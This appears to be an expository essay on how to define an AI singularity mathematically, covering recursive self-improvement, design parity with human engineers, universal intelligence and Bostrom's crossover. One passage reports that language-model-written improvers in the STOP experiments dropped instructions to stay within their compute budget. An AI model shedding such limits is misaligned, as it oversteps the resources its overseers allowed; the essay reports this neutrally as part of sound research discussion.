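# Defining an AI singularity mathematically: recursive self-improvement and the point where algorithms match human designers

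## What a definition of the singularity has to specify

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machines take over the design of machines, each generation improves on the last, and technical progress becomes too fast for people to manage or foresee. The idea dates from the 1950s. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technical change and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. The word spread widely after *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a symposium paper by a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Between 1958 and 1993, the statistician I. J. Good published the argument on which most later work rests.

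### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

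Good makes three claims in this passage. The parity claim is that some machine designs machines at least as well as people do. The succession claim is that each machine then designs a better one. The acceleration claim is that the process speeds up without limit, and Good supports it with little more than the word "unquestionably".

Parity can be a much weaker condition than the one Good set, because the argument depends only on skill at design. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had already asked only for a machine "good enough" to start designing a better one. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) goes further in *The Singularity*, pointing out that the loop could in principle start with a system far below human level overall, provided it could improve itself.

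Chalmers also explains the step from parity with human designers to a succession of better machines. Suppose people design a machine, M1, that is a better designer than they are. M1 can then design a better machine than any that people can design. Since M1 is itself a machine that people can design, it can design a machine better than itself, M2. If M2 is also a better designer than M1, the same reasoning yields M3, and so on, as long as each machine uses its ability to design a better one.

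The argument establishes that each machine is better than its maker, but not by how much. Chalmers considers a case where the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5. If they keep halving forever, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, so there is no intelligence explosion even though every machine improves on the last. To rule this out, Chalmers also has to assume the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument. It is a claim about how design works, and the logic of the argument gives no reason to believe it.

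Succession is also silent about time. A series with a century between machines would satisfy it. The usual argument for acceleration is a separate one, about speed, which Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose designers need two years of work to double the speed of processors. Once the designers are themselves programs running on those processors, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total is

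$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years.}$$

In theory, infinitely many doublings in speed fit inside four years, though physical limits would prevent this. None of these machines has to be more intelligent than the one before it, which is why Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent.

### Which of these people call the singularity

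*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity". The Singularity Institute, a research organisation, used the word for the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, which requires machines to surpass humans but not to improve themselves recursively. Chalmers's "core" sense is Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, whether or not the process speeds up or runs to infinity. His "very strict" sense requires speed and intelligence to go to infinity. Another of Sandberg's nine meanings is the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of runaway growth.

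Vinge added a limit on human prediction. He described a point past which existing models are useless, and reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". The same essay is inconsistent about the essence of the singularity, first calling it superhuman intelligence and later the intellectual runaway. Twelve years later, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) explained the choice of word with two analogies. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing there has to be infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know.

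The prediction sense is the hardest to formalise because it depends on who is predicting. It can also hold when all three of Good's claims fail. Yudkowsky (2007), who sorted singularity talk into three schools, illustrates the unpredictability view with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which never designed anything but whose moves can be predicted only by someone who plays chess at its level. His larger complaint is that the schools' mild claims support one another but their strong claims contradict one another. For example, extending today's smooth hardware trend to 2099 contradicts both the claim that superhuman minds make the future unpredictable and the claim that they speed up progress.

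### What a mathematical singularity is

Take the function

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{t^* - t}$$

where $t$ is time and $t^*$ is some set date, say year 10. At year 0 the value is 0.1. At year 9 it is 1, at year 9.9 it is 10, and at year 9.99 it is 100. Pick any number, however large, and the curve passes it before year 10. At year 10 itself the formula divides by zero and has no value. This is what Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, means by a singularity in a model of AI progress: capability exceeds every finite level before some finite time. Such growth is singular growth.

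The slope of this curve is $1/(t^*-t)^2$, which equals $A^2$. So whenever $A$ doubles, its slope quadruples, and each doubling takes half of the remaining time. An exponential that doubles every year also gets steeper forever, but it is finite at every date. "Accelerates without limit" therefore describes both curves, and Ord shows that growth can also fall between them, eventually overtaking every exponential without ever becoming infinite at a finite time.

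The most famous singular curve describes world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two students fitted 24 population estimates, spanning some two thousand years, with very nearly a constant divided by the time left until 13 November 2026. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the curve beat many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and real population began to fall behind it around 1993. When the date came, UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) described the failed model as exponential growth, which could never have produced a doomsday date.

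A model with a singularity can thus be useful for decades before it fails. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects AI capability to become infinite; they expect the model to stop fitting some time before $t^*$. Sandberg warns against dismissing the whole subject as unphysical because the word "singularity" suggests infinity. The term still causes confusion. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity and also that the change was part of "one crazy exponential". Both statements can be true only if he did not mean a mathematical singularity.

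### Six blanks to fill

An algorithm is a procedure that solves every problem of some kind, such as putting any list of names in order, and is exact enough to follow without judgement. A program is an algorithm written in a language that a computer can run. A designer is anything, human or program, that takes a problem and returns an algorithm for solving it. Since a program is text, one program can read or write another, and designing a better designer is also a problem that a designer can be given. A score function assigns a number to each program or designer, so that one can compare any two.

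Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a process in which each AI system helps produce a successor that is better at producing successors. Ord uses the term broadly, including for cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, uses a stricter definition, which requires a system to get better at improving itself and to escape diminishing returns. Ord's usage is more practical because it leaves open whether the gains will last, which should be discovered rather than settled by definition. It also keeps RSI distinct from an "intelligence explosion", which is rapidly escalating capability driven by RSI.

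A formal definition of the singularity has to specify the problems, the score, the resources, the human baseline, the rule for producing successors and the growth condition.

How remarkable a singularity is depends on which problems the definition covers. *Machine Learning Futures 6*, a 2016 essay, describes a "technological singularity of precision" that occurred when people built machine tools that could make other tools more precise than any made by hand. This counts as a singularity if the set of problems is narrow enough. If the set is broad, software that improves in one area may get worse in another, as Yampolskiy notes, and then nobody can say whether the new version is better overall. Some problems also can't be done any better once they are solved perfectly. Computers already play checkers perfectly, so no later machine can play it better.

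A definition also has to specify how programs are scored. The score might count problems solved, errors made or computing time used, and these can rank the same two programs differently. The scale matters too. If successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8, their scores accelerate, but on a base-2 logarithmic scale the same machines score 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is steady growth. Chalmers concedes that almost any measure of intelligence on which the argument for an explosion succeeds can be rescaled so that the argument fails. He also shows that the argument can use another capacity in place of intelligence, perhaps programming ability, as long as increasing it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with that capacity. It is then a separate question whether scientific skill, or anything else people care about, would increase along with it.

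A definition has to specify resources because almost any system does better with more of them. Yampolskiy does not count a program that gains speed from extra memory as recursively improving, though one that engineers a faster kind of memory would qualify. The definition also has to specify which humans the machine is compared with and what resources they have. Good compared it with a single person, any man "however clever". Chalmers uses "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for those beyond the most intelligent human, a much higher threshold. Neither mentions tools, which also affect the comparison. Vinge guessed in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. Real engineering is done by teams with computers, libraries and months to spend, and a machine that beats one expert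 in an afternoon may lose to such a team.

The rule for producing successors specifies what may change between generations and who changes it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop in which AI improves only software, one that also improves chip technology, and one that also expands chip production. Training a new model takes far less time than building a factory, so a definition that allows only software changes describes a process with a different speed and different limits from one that allows all three. The rule must also specify how much human help is allowed and whether a machine can produce anything more complex than itself. Von Neumann proposed a threshold of complexity for this ability.

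The last requirement is a growth condition, which need not mention infinity. Muehlhauser (2012) requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Chalmers says that if superintelligence takes a hundredfold increase in some capacity, the loop only has to continue for enough generations to reach it. At a gain of 10 per cent per generation, that takes 49 generations. They would last about half a century at a year each, which few would call an explosion, but less than a year at a week each. A growth condition based on the number of generations, without their length, does not distinguish between these cases.

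### Parity without succession

Each of the three claims can be true without the others. In Sandberg's simplest model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly, so machines overtake people without any acceleration. Yampolskiy describes an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20 per cent, then 3 per cent, and after a few more rounds nothing. It would then have improved itself more than once while remaining far less capable than a human designer.

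An imaginary machine, D, is tested on a hundred tasks in algorithm design. The hundredth task is to design a designer that solves more of the other ninety-nine than D does. The score is the number of tasks solved, and the baseline is a team of ten engineers with one server and one month, the same resources D gets. D and the engineers solve the same eighty tasks, which don't include the hundredth, so D has reached parity. But the best successor D can design is a copy of itself, so the scores of successive generations are 80, 80, 80. D might still be worth a lot of money, since its owner could run a thousand copies.

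Good's argument does not apply to D, because it starts from a machine that surpasses its makers, and D only equals them. If D solved eighty-one tasks, it would surpass them, but whether it could then build a better designer would depend on which task was the extra one. If the extra task were a sorting problem, D would beat the human team and still be unable to build a better designer, so each successive designer would also score 81.

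## When an algorithm designs algorithms as well as people do

The imaginary machine in the last example tied with ten engineers because both sides solved eighty tasks and every task counted equally. In real work some design problems come up daily and others once in a decade, so a usable definition of parity needs a weight for each problem. It also needs a finer score than solved or unsolved, since one algorithm can be far more useful than another that solves the same problem.

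### The parity condition

From here on, let $D$ stand for any designer, human or machine. The problems come from a probability distribution $P$, which is a set of possible problems together with how often each one turns up. One of them, $x$, might be to find short delivery routes through any list of addresses. $D$ receives $x$ and a budget $b$ of time, computing power and money, and returns an algorithm, $D(x,b)$. A score function $S$ gives that algorithm a number from 0 to 1. The quality of the designer is its average score:

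$$Q(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\,S(D(x,b),\,x)\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over problems, each weighted by how often $P$ produces it. If the designer can return different algorithms for the same problem, the average also covers that variation. A machine $M$ has reached design parity with a human baseline $H$ when $Q(M) \ge Q(H)$.

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used nearly the same definition for a working system. Their designer is an "improver", a short program that takes a task and a first attempt at solving it, asks a language model for better attempts, and returns the best one. They define a good improver as one whose solutions have a high expected score over a distribution of tasks.

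An average can hide a great deal. Suppose there are only two types of problem, routing and scheduling. The machine scores 0.9 on routing and 0.5 on scheduling, while people score 0.6 and 0.8. If routing makes up a share $w$ of the problems, then

$$Q(M) = 0.9w + 0.5(1-w) = 0.5 + 0.4w$$

$$Q(H) = 0.6w + 0.8(1-w) = 0.8 - 0.2w$$

The two are equal when $0.6w = 0.3$, so at a weight of one half.

| Share of routing problems | Machine | People | Parity? |
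|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.72 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Yes, exactly |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.68 | Yes |

Neither side changes between the top row and the bottom row. From the same test results, a company that mostly plans routes and one that mostly plans shifts could correctly draw opposite conclusions about whether the machine has reached parity.

Real results are at least this uneven. Zelikman and colleagues let an improver rewrite itself while they scored it on one task, then tested the result on five new ones. Its score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent on a version of the quadratic assignment problem, where facilities must be placed at locations as cheaply as possible. The rewriting therefore produced a huge gain or almost none, depending on which task the user cares about.

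Computing $Q$ exactly requires running through every problem in $P$, so testers estimate it from a sample, as Zelikman and colleagues did. If the scores in the bottom row of the table are shares of problems solved, and each side gets its own 100 random problems, the difference between their results has a standard error of about 6.4 percentage points, more than the true difference of 6. The testers would need about 450 problems a side to bring the standard error down to half the gap. A few dozen problems therefore provide little support for a claim of parity unless the gap is wide.

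### What makes one algorithm better than another

The score $S$ has to combine several qualities. The most familiar is speed. An algorithm's running time depends on the size of its input, $n$. Suppose one method of matching up $n$ records takes $n^2$ steps and a second takes $100\,n\log_2 n$, where $\log_2 n$ is the number of times you can halve $n$ before you get to 1. Theorists usually classify algorithms by how their running time grows for very large inputs, ignoring constant factors such as the 100. By that standard, the second method is clearly better.

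For 100 records, though, the simple method takes 10,000 steps and the clever one about 66,000. The clever method overtakes only near $n = 1{,}000$. At a million records it needs about two billion steps against a trillion, making it about 500 times as fast. Returning the simple method is therefore right for a customer with 300 records but very bad for one with three million. Somebody has to choose the input sizes for the test, and that choice is another set of weights implicit in $S$.

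Memory use and error complicate the comparison further, because there is no natural way to combine them with running time into a single score. A program can often save time by storing results instead of recomputing them, which helps until memory runs out. A route planner that comes within 1 per cent of the shortest route in a second may be more useful than one that takes a week to find the shortest.

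The usual way around this is to limit time and memory and score only accuracy. Zelikman and colleagues did so in their main experiment. The algorithm sees strings of ten bits, each with a label showing whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong. The algorithm must then label new strings, and its score is its average accuracy over 20 such puzzles with a short time limit. The limit keeps the score simple, but an algorithm that uses a tenth of the allowed time scores no higher than an equally accurate one that only just finishes.

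The test must also enforce the budget $b$ in the parity condition, because a round of redesign may remove an instruction to stay within it. At first the researchers wrote the budget into the instructions that the improver passed to the language model, but later versions of the improver, which the model had written, dropped those instructions.

### Why the weights cannot be equal

The no-free-lunch theorems show that, at least for search problems, we can't avoid the argument over $P$ by giving every possible problem the same weight. They cover algorithms that look for good values of an unknown function by trying inputs one at a time. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) gives the original result: any two such algorithms, if they are deterministic and never try the same input twice, perform equally well on average over all possible functions on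 a given search space. This holds for any measure of performance based on the values they find.

For example, suppose three boxes, A, B and C, each contain a coin or nothing, which allows eight arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes and wins by finding at least one coin. A fixed searcher always opens A and then B. An adaptive searcher opens C, then A if C had a coin and B if it didn't. The fixed searcher loses only when A and B are both empty, and the adaptive one only when B and C are both empty. Each of these happens in two arrangements, so both searchers win in six of the eight. If C always contains a coin, only four arrangements remain, and the adaptive searcher wins in all four while the fixed one wins in three.

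If all functions are weighted equally, every searcher gets the same average score, so a machine that searched at random would match the best people.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the chance that an algorithm reaches a given level of performance as a sum over all functions. Each function adds its probability of being encountered if the algorithm reaches that level on it, and zero otherwise. The sum combines a list of numbers describing the algorithm with a list describing the world, and performance depends on how well the two line up. Wolpert, who helped to prove the original theorems, does not believe that all functions are equally likely in practice, but he uses that case to compare algorithms without assuming anything about the world.

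Practical design problems are unlikely to meet the conditions for a tie. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact conditions for a finite set of functions. The functions must all be equally likely, and the set must be closed under permutation, meaning that if it contains a function, it also contains every function made by shuffling that function's values among its inputs. On a map of a mountain range, for example, neighbouring points have similar heights, and shuffling those heights produces noise unlike any real terrain. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* likewise questions whether the problems of interest include every possible function, since so many functions would never arise in practice.

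Wolpert fairly replies that showing the world departs from uniformity does not tell you which algorithm to use, because you also need to know how it departs. A designer can usually learn from a description of the problem as well as from trial and error. Zelikman and colleagues gave their improver both the score function and a description of it, and found that it made non-trivial improvements less often when they replaced the source code with plain English. The theorems therefore do not rule out a machine that designs algorithms better than people across everything people care about, but a claim of parity must specify $P$.

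### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offered a way to choose the weights on principle in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and make this exact with the formula

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is an agent, meaning anything that takes actions in response to what it observes. An environment $\mu$ sends it observations and rewards, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect there. $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit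 description. This weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

The formula is a weighted sum of performances, like $Q$, but it measures something rather different. Legg and Hutter work out that Deep Blue would score below a very simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have paid off, because chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless everywhere else. By the same reasoning, a machine that designed algorithms brilliantly but could do nothing else would have a very low universal intelligence, even though it could set off Good's intelligence explosion. The formula also sets no limit on thinking time. The agent and the environment take turns, so an agent could think for a century before each move without lowering its score.

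Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because $K$ is uncomputable. You may find a short program for an environment, but no general procedure can confirm that it is the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable and set out to build a practical test from an approximation of it. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, is also uncomputable.

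Even a good approximation would leave the weights open to dispute, because they depend on the reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs the shortest program. Changing the machine changes every $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable machines. But because $K$ is in the exponent, a shift of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

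Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a legitimate choice of weights can give 99.9 per cent of the total to a single environment, one in which a particular first action brings full reward forever and any other brings none. An agent that happens to start with the rewarded action then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. Depending on the choice of reference machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score close to the maximum.

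These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has a good test of naturalness. One could require that programs translate easily to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists the choice of weights as a reason why AIXI may fail to learn the best behaviour, and notes that making the agent explore more can help. More exploration changes the agent, but the score still depends on the reference machine as much as before.

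*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. That rejection seems right for defining parity, because an environment with a short description may interest no one, and the problems that hold up AI research don't have short descriptions.

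One could drop the weights and require the machine to match people on every problem type and beat them on at least one. For a short list of problem types, this condition is sensible and demanding, and whether a machine meets it doesn't depend on the mix of problems. Over all computable environments, however, Leike and Hutter prove that no policy can beat another in this way, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes its rival.

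The remaining option is to choose $P$ for a purpose. If the purpose is to tell whether machines can take over the design of machines, $P$ should cover the problems that come up in building the next AI system, weighted by how much the work depends on them. This distribution is less elegant than $2^{-K}$, but people could at least sample from it.

### Would anyone notice an intelligence explosion?

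A machine might pass the parity test simply by being fast. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks what it would mean for intelligence, rather than speed, to explode. He imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world, run on ever more powerful computers, and considers what the extra power does.

If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If it goes into adding more minds, no individual becomes more intelligent, though the society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. Outside observers see everything accelerate until they can't follow it, and eventually they may see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. So perhaps nobody, inside or outside, would ever observe an intelligence explosion, and Hutter wonders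 in what sense one would have happened.

Speed has some bearing on intelligence. If a mind speeds up and its surroundings don't, it has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, up to the limit of what anyone can extract from the information. If only the surroundings speed up, the mind gets more information for each decision but less time to consider it. Hutter concludes that the border between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. The computer scientist Toby Walsh separates the two more firmly. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises his argument that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

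Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, shows how much speed alone could matter. If hardware kept improving at its historical rate, a human-level AI program would run about 1,000 times as fast as a person ten years after its invention, at the same hardware cost. It could read a book in a second and produce a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Hall admits that it is hard not to think of this as a more powerful intellect, but still tries to distinguish speed from intellectual power.

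The choice of budget in the parity condition can separate design skill from speed. If $b$ is a number of computing steps, a program gets the same $Q$ on fast and slow hardware. If $b$ is a calendar month, faster hardware raises $Q$ because the designer can try more ideas before the deadline. A tester who reports both figures can see how much of a machine's success comes from speed. Comparing people by computing steps is harder because nobody agrees on how to count the steps in a brain.

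Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper limit. In a world of only noughts and crosses, intelligence could not explode, however fast the players became, because that game, like checkers, has a perfect strategy that players can find. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no computer could ever search far enough to find it, so players could keep improving without reaching it. The universal score $\Upsilon$ has AIXI as its upper limit. This seems to make an explosion impossible, though Hutter notes that stretching the scale can make progress towards a limit look infinite. He also suggests that a tiny lead near the limit might decide who survives, and compares this to races won by a split second, an analogy he calls weak. He doubts that humans are close to the limit but cannot rule it out.

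$Q$ also cannot exceed 1, so if people score 0.7, a machine can score at most 0.3 higher, however much better its algorithms are. The parity condition can therefore mark when machines catch up with people, but it is poorly suited to measuring how much they improve afterwards. Tracking that improvement requires continually adding harder problems or using a different measure.

### Which people, with which tools

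So far a single number, $Q(H)$, has represented how well people design algorithms. It could be the score of the median working programmer, the best living specialist, or the whole profession. These scores differ enormously, partly because a group can succeed where most of its members fail. Suppose each of ten engineers has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem, and their failures are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97 per cent. A machine that solves half of such problems does much better than any one engineer but far worse than the ten together. In practice colleagues share training and blind spots, so the group's true figure would be lower, though still above that of one engineer.

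The same calculation applies to machines, so comparing a machine with an expert at equal time can give a different result from comparing them at equal cost. Suppose an expert takes 100 hours over a problem, costs \$10,000, and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. One run of the machine takes 2 hours, costs \$500, and succeeds 5 per cent of the time. Assume that the runs are independent and that a quick check shows whether an answer is right.

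| Basis of comparison | Runs allowed | Machine's success rate | Expert's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 1 | 5% | 70% |
| Equal cost | 20 | 64% | 70% |
| Equal time, one run after another | 50 | 92% | 70% |

The machine matches human designers on time but not on cost. If the price of a run halved, \$10,000 would buy 40 runs, and the machine would match them on cost too, with no change in its ability. This result depends heavily on being able to check answers quickly. For problems where judging an answer is as hard as finding one, 50 attempts would produce 50 answers with no quick way to choose among them.

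The human baseline also depends on the tools people are allowed to use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sets it at a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids now available in developed countries. Those aids include any software on sale, so the baseline rises every year unless the definition specifies a date. A machine might match people using the tools of 2014 but still do worse than people using today's tools.

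A stricter test lets people use the machine they are competing against. If they submit its answer whenever they can't improve on it, they never score lower than the machine, and parity means that the scores are exactly equal. This test measures whether people still add anything. Comparing the machine with unaided people shows only whether it could replace someone who had no access to it, and hardly any engineers are still in that position.

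Chalmers's argument for a succession of machines begins with a machine that designs better than its makers, so the makers are the right baseline for the singularity. They are a well-equipped, well-funded team of specialists who will use every AI tool they have. An algorithm that matches the median programmer may transform the labour market, but that alone gives no reason to expect it to design a better successor than its makers would have built.

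*AGI Safety Literature Review* also includes Walsh's objection that it is anthropocentric to suppose that rapid self-improvement starts somewhere around human level. Nothing in the mathematics of algorithms singles out human ability. Human level still matters because people currently design the algorithms, and parity is the point from which they can hand over the work without losing quality.

### Crossover

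Bostrom proposes a different threshold, the "crossover", which doesn't require comparing abilities. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on his book, quotes his definition of it as the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from other people's work on it. The post restates this as the point where a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs.

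The post illustrates this with Google. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spend about 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its labour. The next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times as fast, so the feedback is real but negligible. If Google's products also drove its employees to work, fed them and organised their thoughts, a 10 per cent improvement in everything might make the staff nearly 10 per cent more productive, and the company would be near crossover.

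Parity and crossover can come in either order. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and that contributions add up. One copy of a machine that exactly matches a researcher does only a thousandth as much work as the researchers combined, so the laboratory has parity without crossover. If the machine is half as productive as a researcher, 3,000 copies do the work of 1,500 people, more than the researchers do, so the laboratory has crossover without parity. When copies are cheap, the order Bostrom expects, with machines passing human level before crossover, looks far from certain.

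Crossover is hard to define when the contributions of the machine and of people can't simply be added together. If the machine writes all the code and people supply all the chips, progress stops when either side stops, and there is no fact about which is mainly responsible. Crossover also shifts with outside conditions. For example, if people put more effort into improving the system, the system has to contribute more to provide the larger share.

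Bostrom models progress with a simple equation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expects a feedback loop to take hold after crossover, because a more capable system then provides more of the effort.

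In a toy model, nothing sudden happens at crossover. People supply 10 units of effort a year, the system supplies $A$ units, where $A$ is its capability, and recalcitrance stays at 10. The system gains 1.1 a year at $A = 1$, 2 at crossover, where $A = 10$, and 11 at $A = 100$. The yearly gains get larger, but as a percentage of capability they fall from 110 per cent to 20 and then 11, because human effort made a bigger difference when the system was small. Any explosion has to come from falling recalcitrance or stronger feedback, and knowing who supplies most of the effort doesn't show whether either exists.

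One commenter on the post objects that Bostrom never shows why a single project should reach crossover. A promising technology often attracts a lot of interest and money without any one project coming close to the rest of the world as a source of useful inputs.

### Building one's equal

Hall points out that if people can build an AI that is exactly their equal, that AI can by assumption build another at the same level, but there is "no logical implication" that either can improve itself without limit. Hall uses "universality" for a level of ability from which a program can do so. Whether such a level exists and whether humans have reached it are both open questions.

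This argument is logically sound, since the imaginary machine that tied with ten engineers could only copy itself. It is weaker if the budget is measured in calendar time. If the makers would have found a better design given a thousand years, a machine that equals them step for step and runs a thousand times as fast could find it in one year. A machine equal to its makers could then build one better than itself. Hall deliberately sets speed aside, and the argument holds fully when the budget is measured in computing steps.

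Hall then asks whether universality is possible, and collects evidence on each side. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an artificial chimpanzee. AM and Eurisko, two learning programs by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, started well but then stopped making progress. There is also a theoretical worry that a system needs strong built-in assumptions about what it will find in order to learn quickly, and these assumptions keep it from learning things that don't fit them.

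On the other side, Hall cites an ideal prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proved can find any regularity in any string of symbols. The method is uncomputable, but nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations. Evolution should have stalled at single cells if the explanation for why Eurisko stalled applied to it, but it didn't. Neanderthal technology stayed much the same for 100,000 years while modern humans kept inventing, which suggests to Hall that our ancestors crossed some mental threshold.

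Hall is most persuaded by the example of science. Individual scientists forget, grow set in their ways and die, but the scientific community has gone on learning with no visible upper bound. If we can build one human-level machine, we can build a community of them, and so reach universality even if the average person falls just short of it. This is a good reason to compare machines with communities rather than individuals, but it is weak proof of unlimited improvement. A few centuries of growth can't show that there is no ceiling, and science had more and more people and better instruments throughout. Even unlimited improvement might not be fast enough for a singularity, since Ord shows that ever larger improvements don't produce one unless the generations get shorter.

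Hall concludes from this that unlimited feedback requires a community of machines at the level of research scientists, and that any takeoff will therefore be slower than people had imagined. His argument for calm rested partly on the expectation, which seemed reasonable to him in 2007, that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That part has held up poorly, because programming was one of the skills language models learned early.

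The idea of a threshold has held up better. When Zelikman and colleagues had improvers rewrite themselves using GPT-4, average performance on the noisy bit-string task rose over one to three rounds. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, performance fell. This suggests that below some level of ability, attempts at self-improvement make performance worse, although the evidence comes from a single task and the language model itself never changed. Even with GPT-4, individual runs did not always improve from one round to the next. One reason the researchers give is that an improver can get better at its ordinary tasks without getting better at improving itself.

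## Sequences of programs that each produce a better one

An improver that gets better at its ordinary tasks but not at improving itself will not keep Good's loop going for long. Attempts to define the loop exactly usually describe a sequence of programs, each of which writes the next. They differ in what must improve along the sequence and who judges whether it has.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoids using "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) as a technical term because some writers reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth and others for growth without human help. METR focuses on the strength of the feedback instead.

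### Three levels of self-modification

Yampolskiy divides self-changing programs into three levels. Plain self-modification alters the code without improving it. Some computer viruses escape detection this way, since each copy looks different but does the same thing.

Weak self-improvement raises performance but keeps the same basic method. A genetic algorithm, for example, repeatedly scores a population of candidate solutions by a fixed measure of success, discards the worst, and mixes and mutates the rest. It usually finds the easy gains early, and later improvements are rarer and smaller.

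The strong level is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, where a system also gets better at improving itself. Such a system could replace its whole algorithm with a different one several times. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example.

The compiler that speeds itself up by 20 per cent, then 3 per cent, then nothing belongs to the weak level. Its total gain is about 24 per cent, since $1.2 \times 1.03 = 1.236$. An optimising compiler has to preserve what a program does, so the faster compiler makes the same changes to any given code as the slower one, only sooner. Once those changes can no longer improve the compiler's own code, running it on itself again returns the same program.

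### Mahoney's improving sequence

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked a mailing list whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement, even in a toy world. He ruled out genetic algorithms, which make random changes and select among them using an outside measure, and simulations in which agents receive outside information about how to improve. If no such model existed, he asked, why believe that humans are on the threshold of real recursive self-improvement?

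By September Mahoney had written his own definition, which Yampolskiy sets out. A goal is a function $G$ that assigns a number to every possible output. Let $P(t)$ be the output of program $P$ when it has $t$ steps to run, or 0 if it has not finished by then. $P$ has the goal $G$ if extra time never lowers $G(P(t))$ and enough extra time always raises it. Roughly, a program $Q$ improves on $P$ if both have the goal $G$ and $Q$'s output scores higher under $G$ in the same time.

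A program $P_1$ is then recursively self-improving if it starts an endless sequence in which each program improves on the last and

$$P_i(-1) = P_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i \ge 1.$$

The input $-1$ is a signal that tells a program to output its successor instead of working on the goal.

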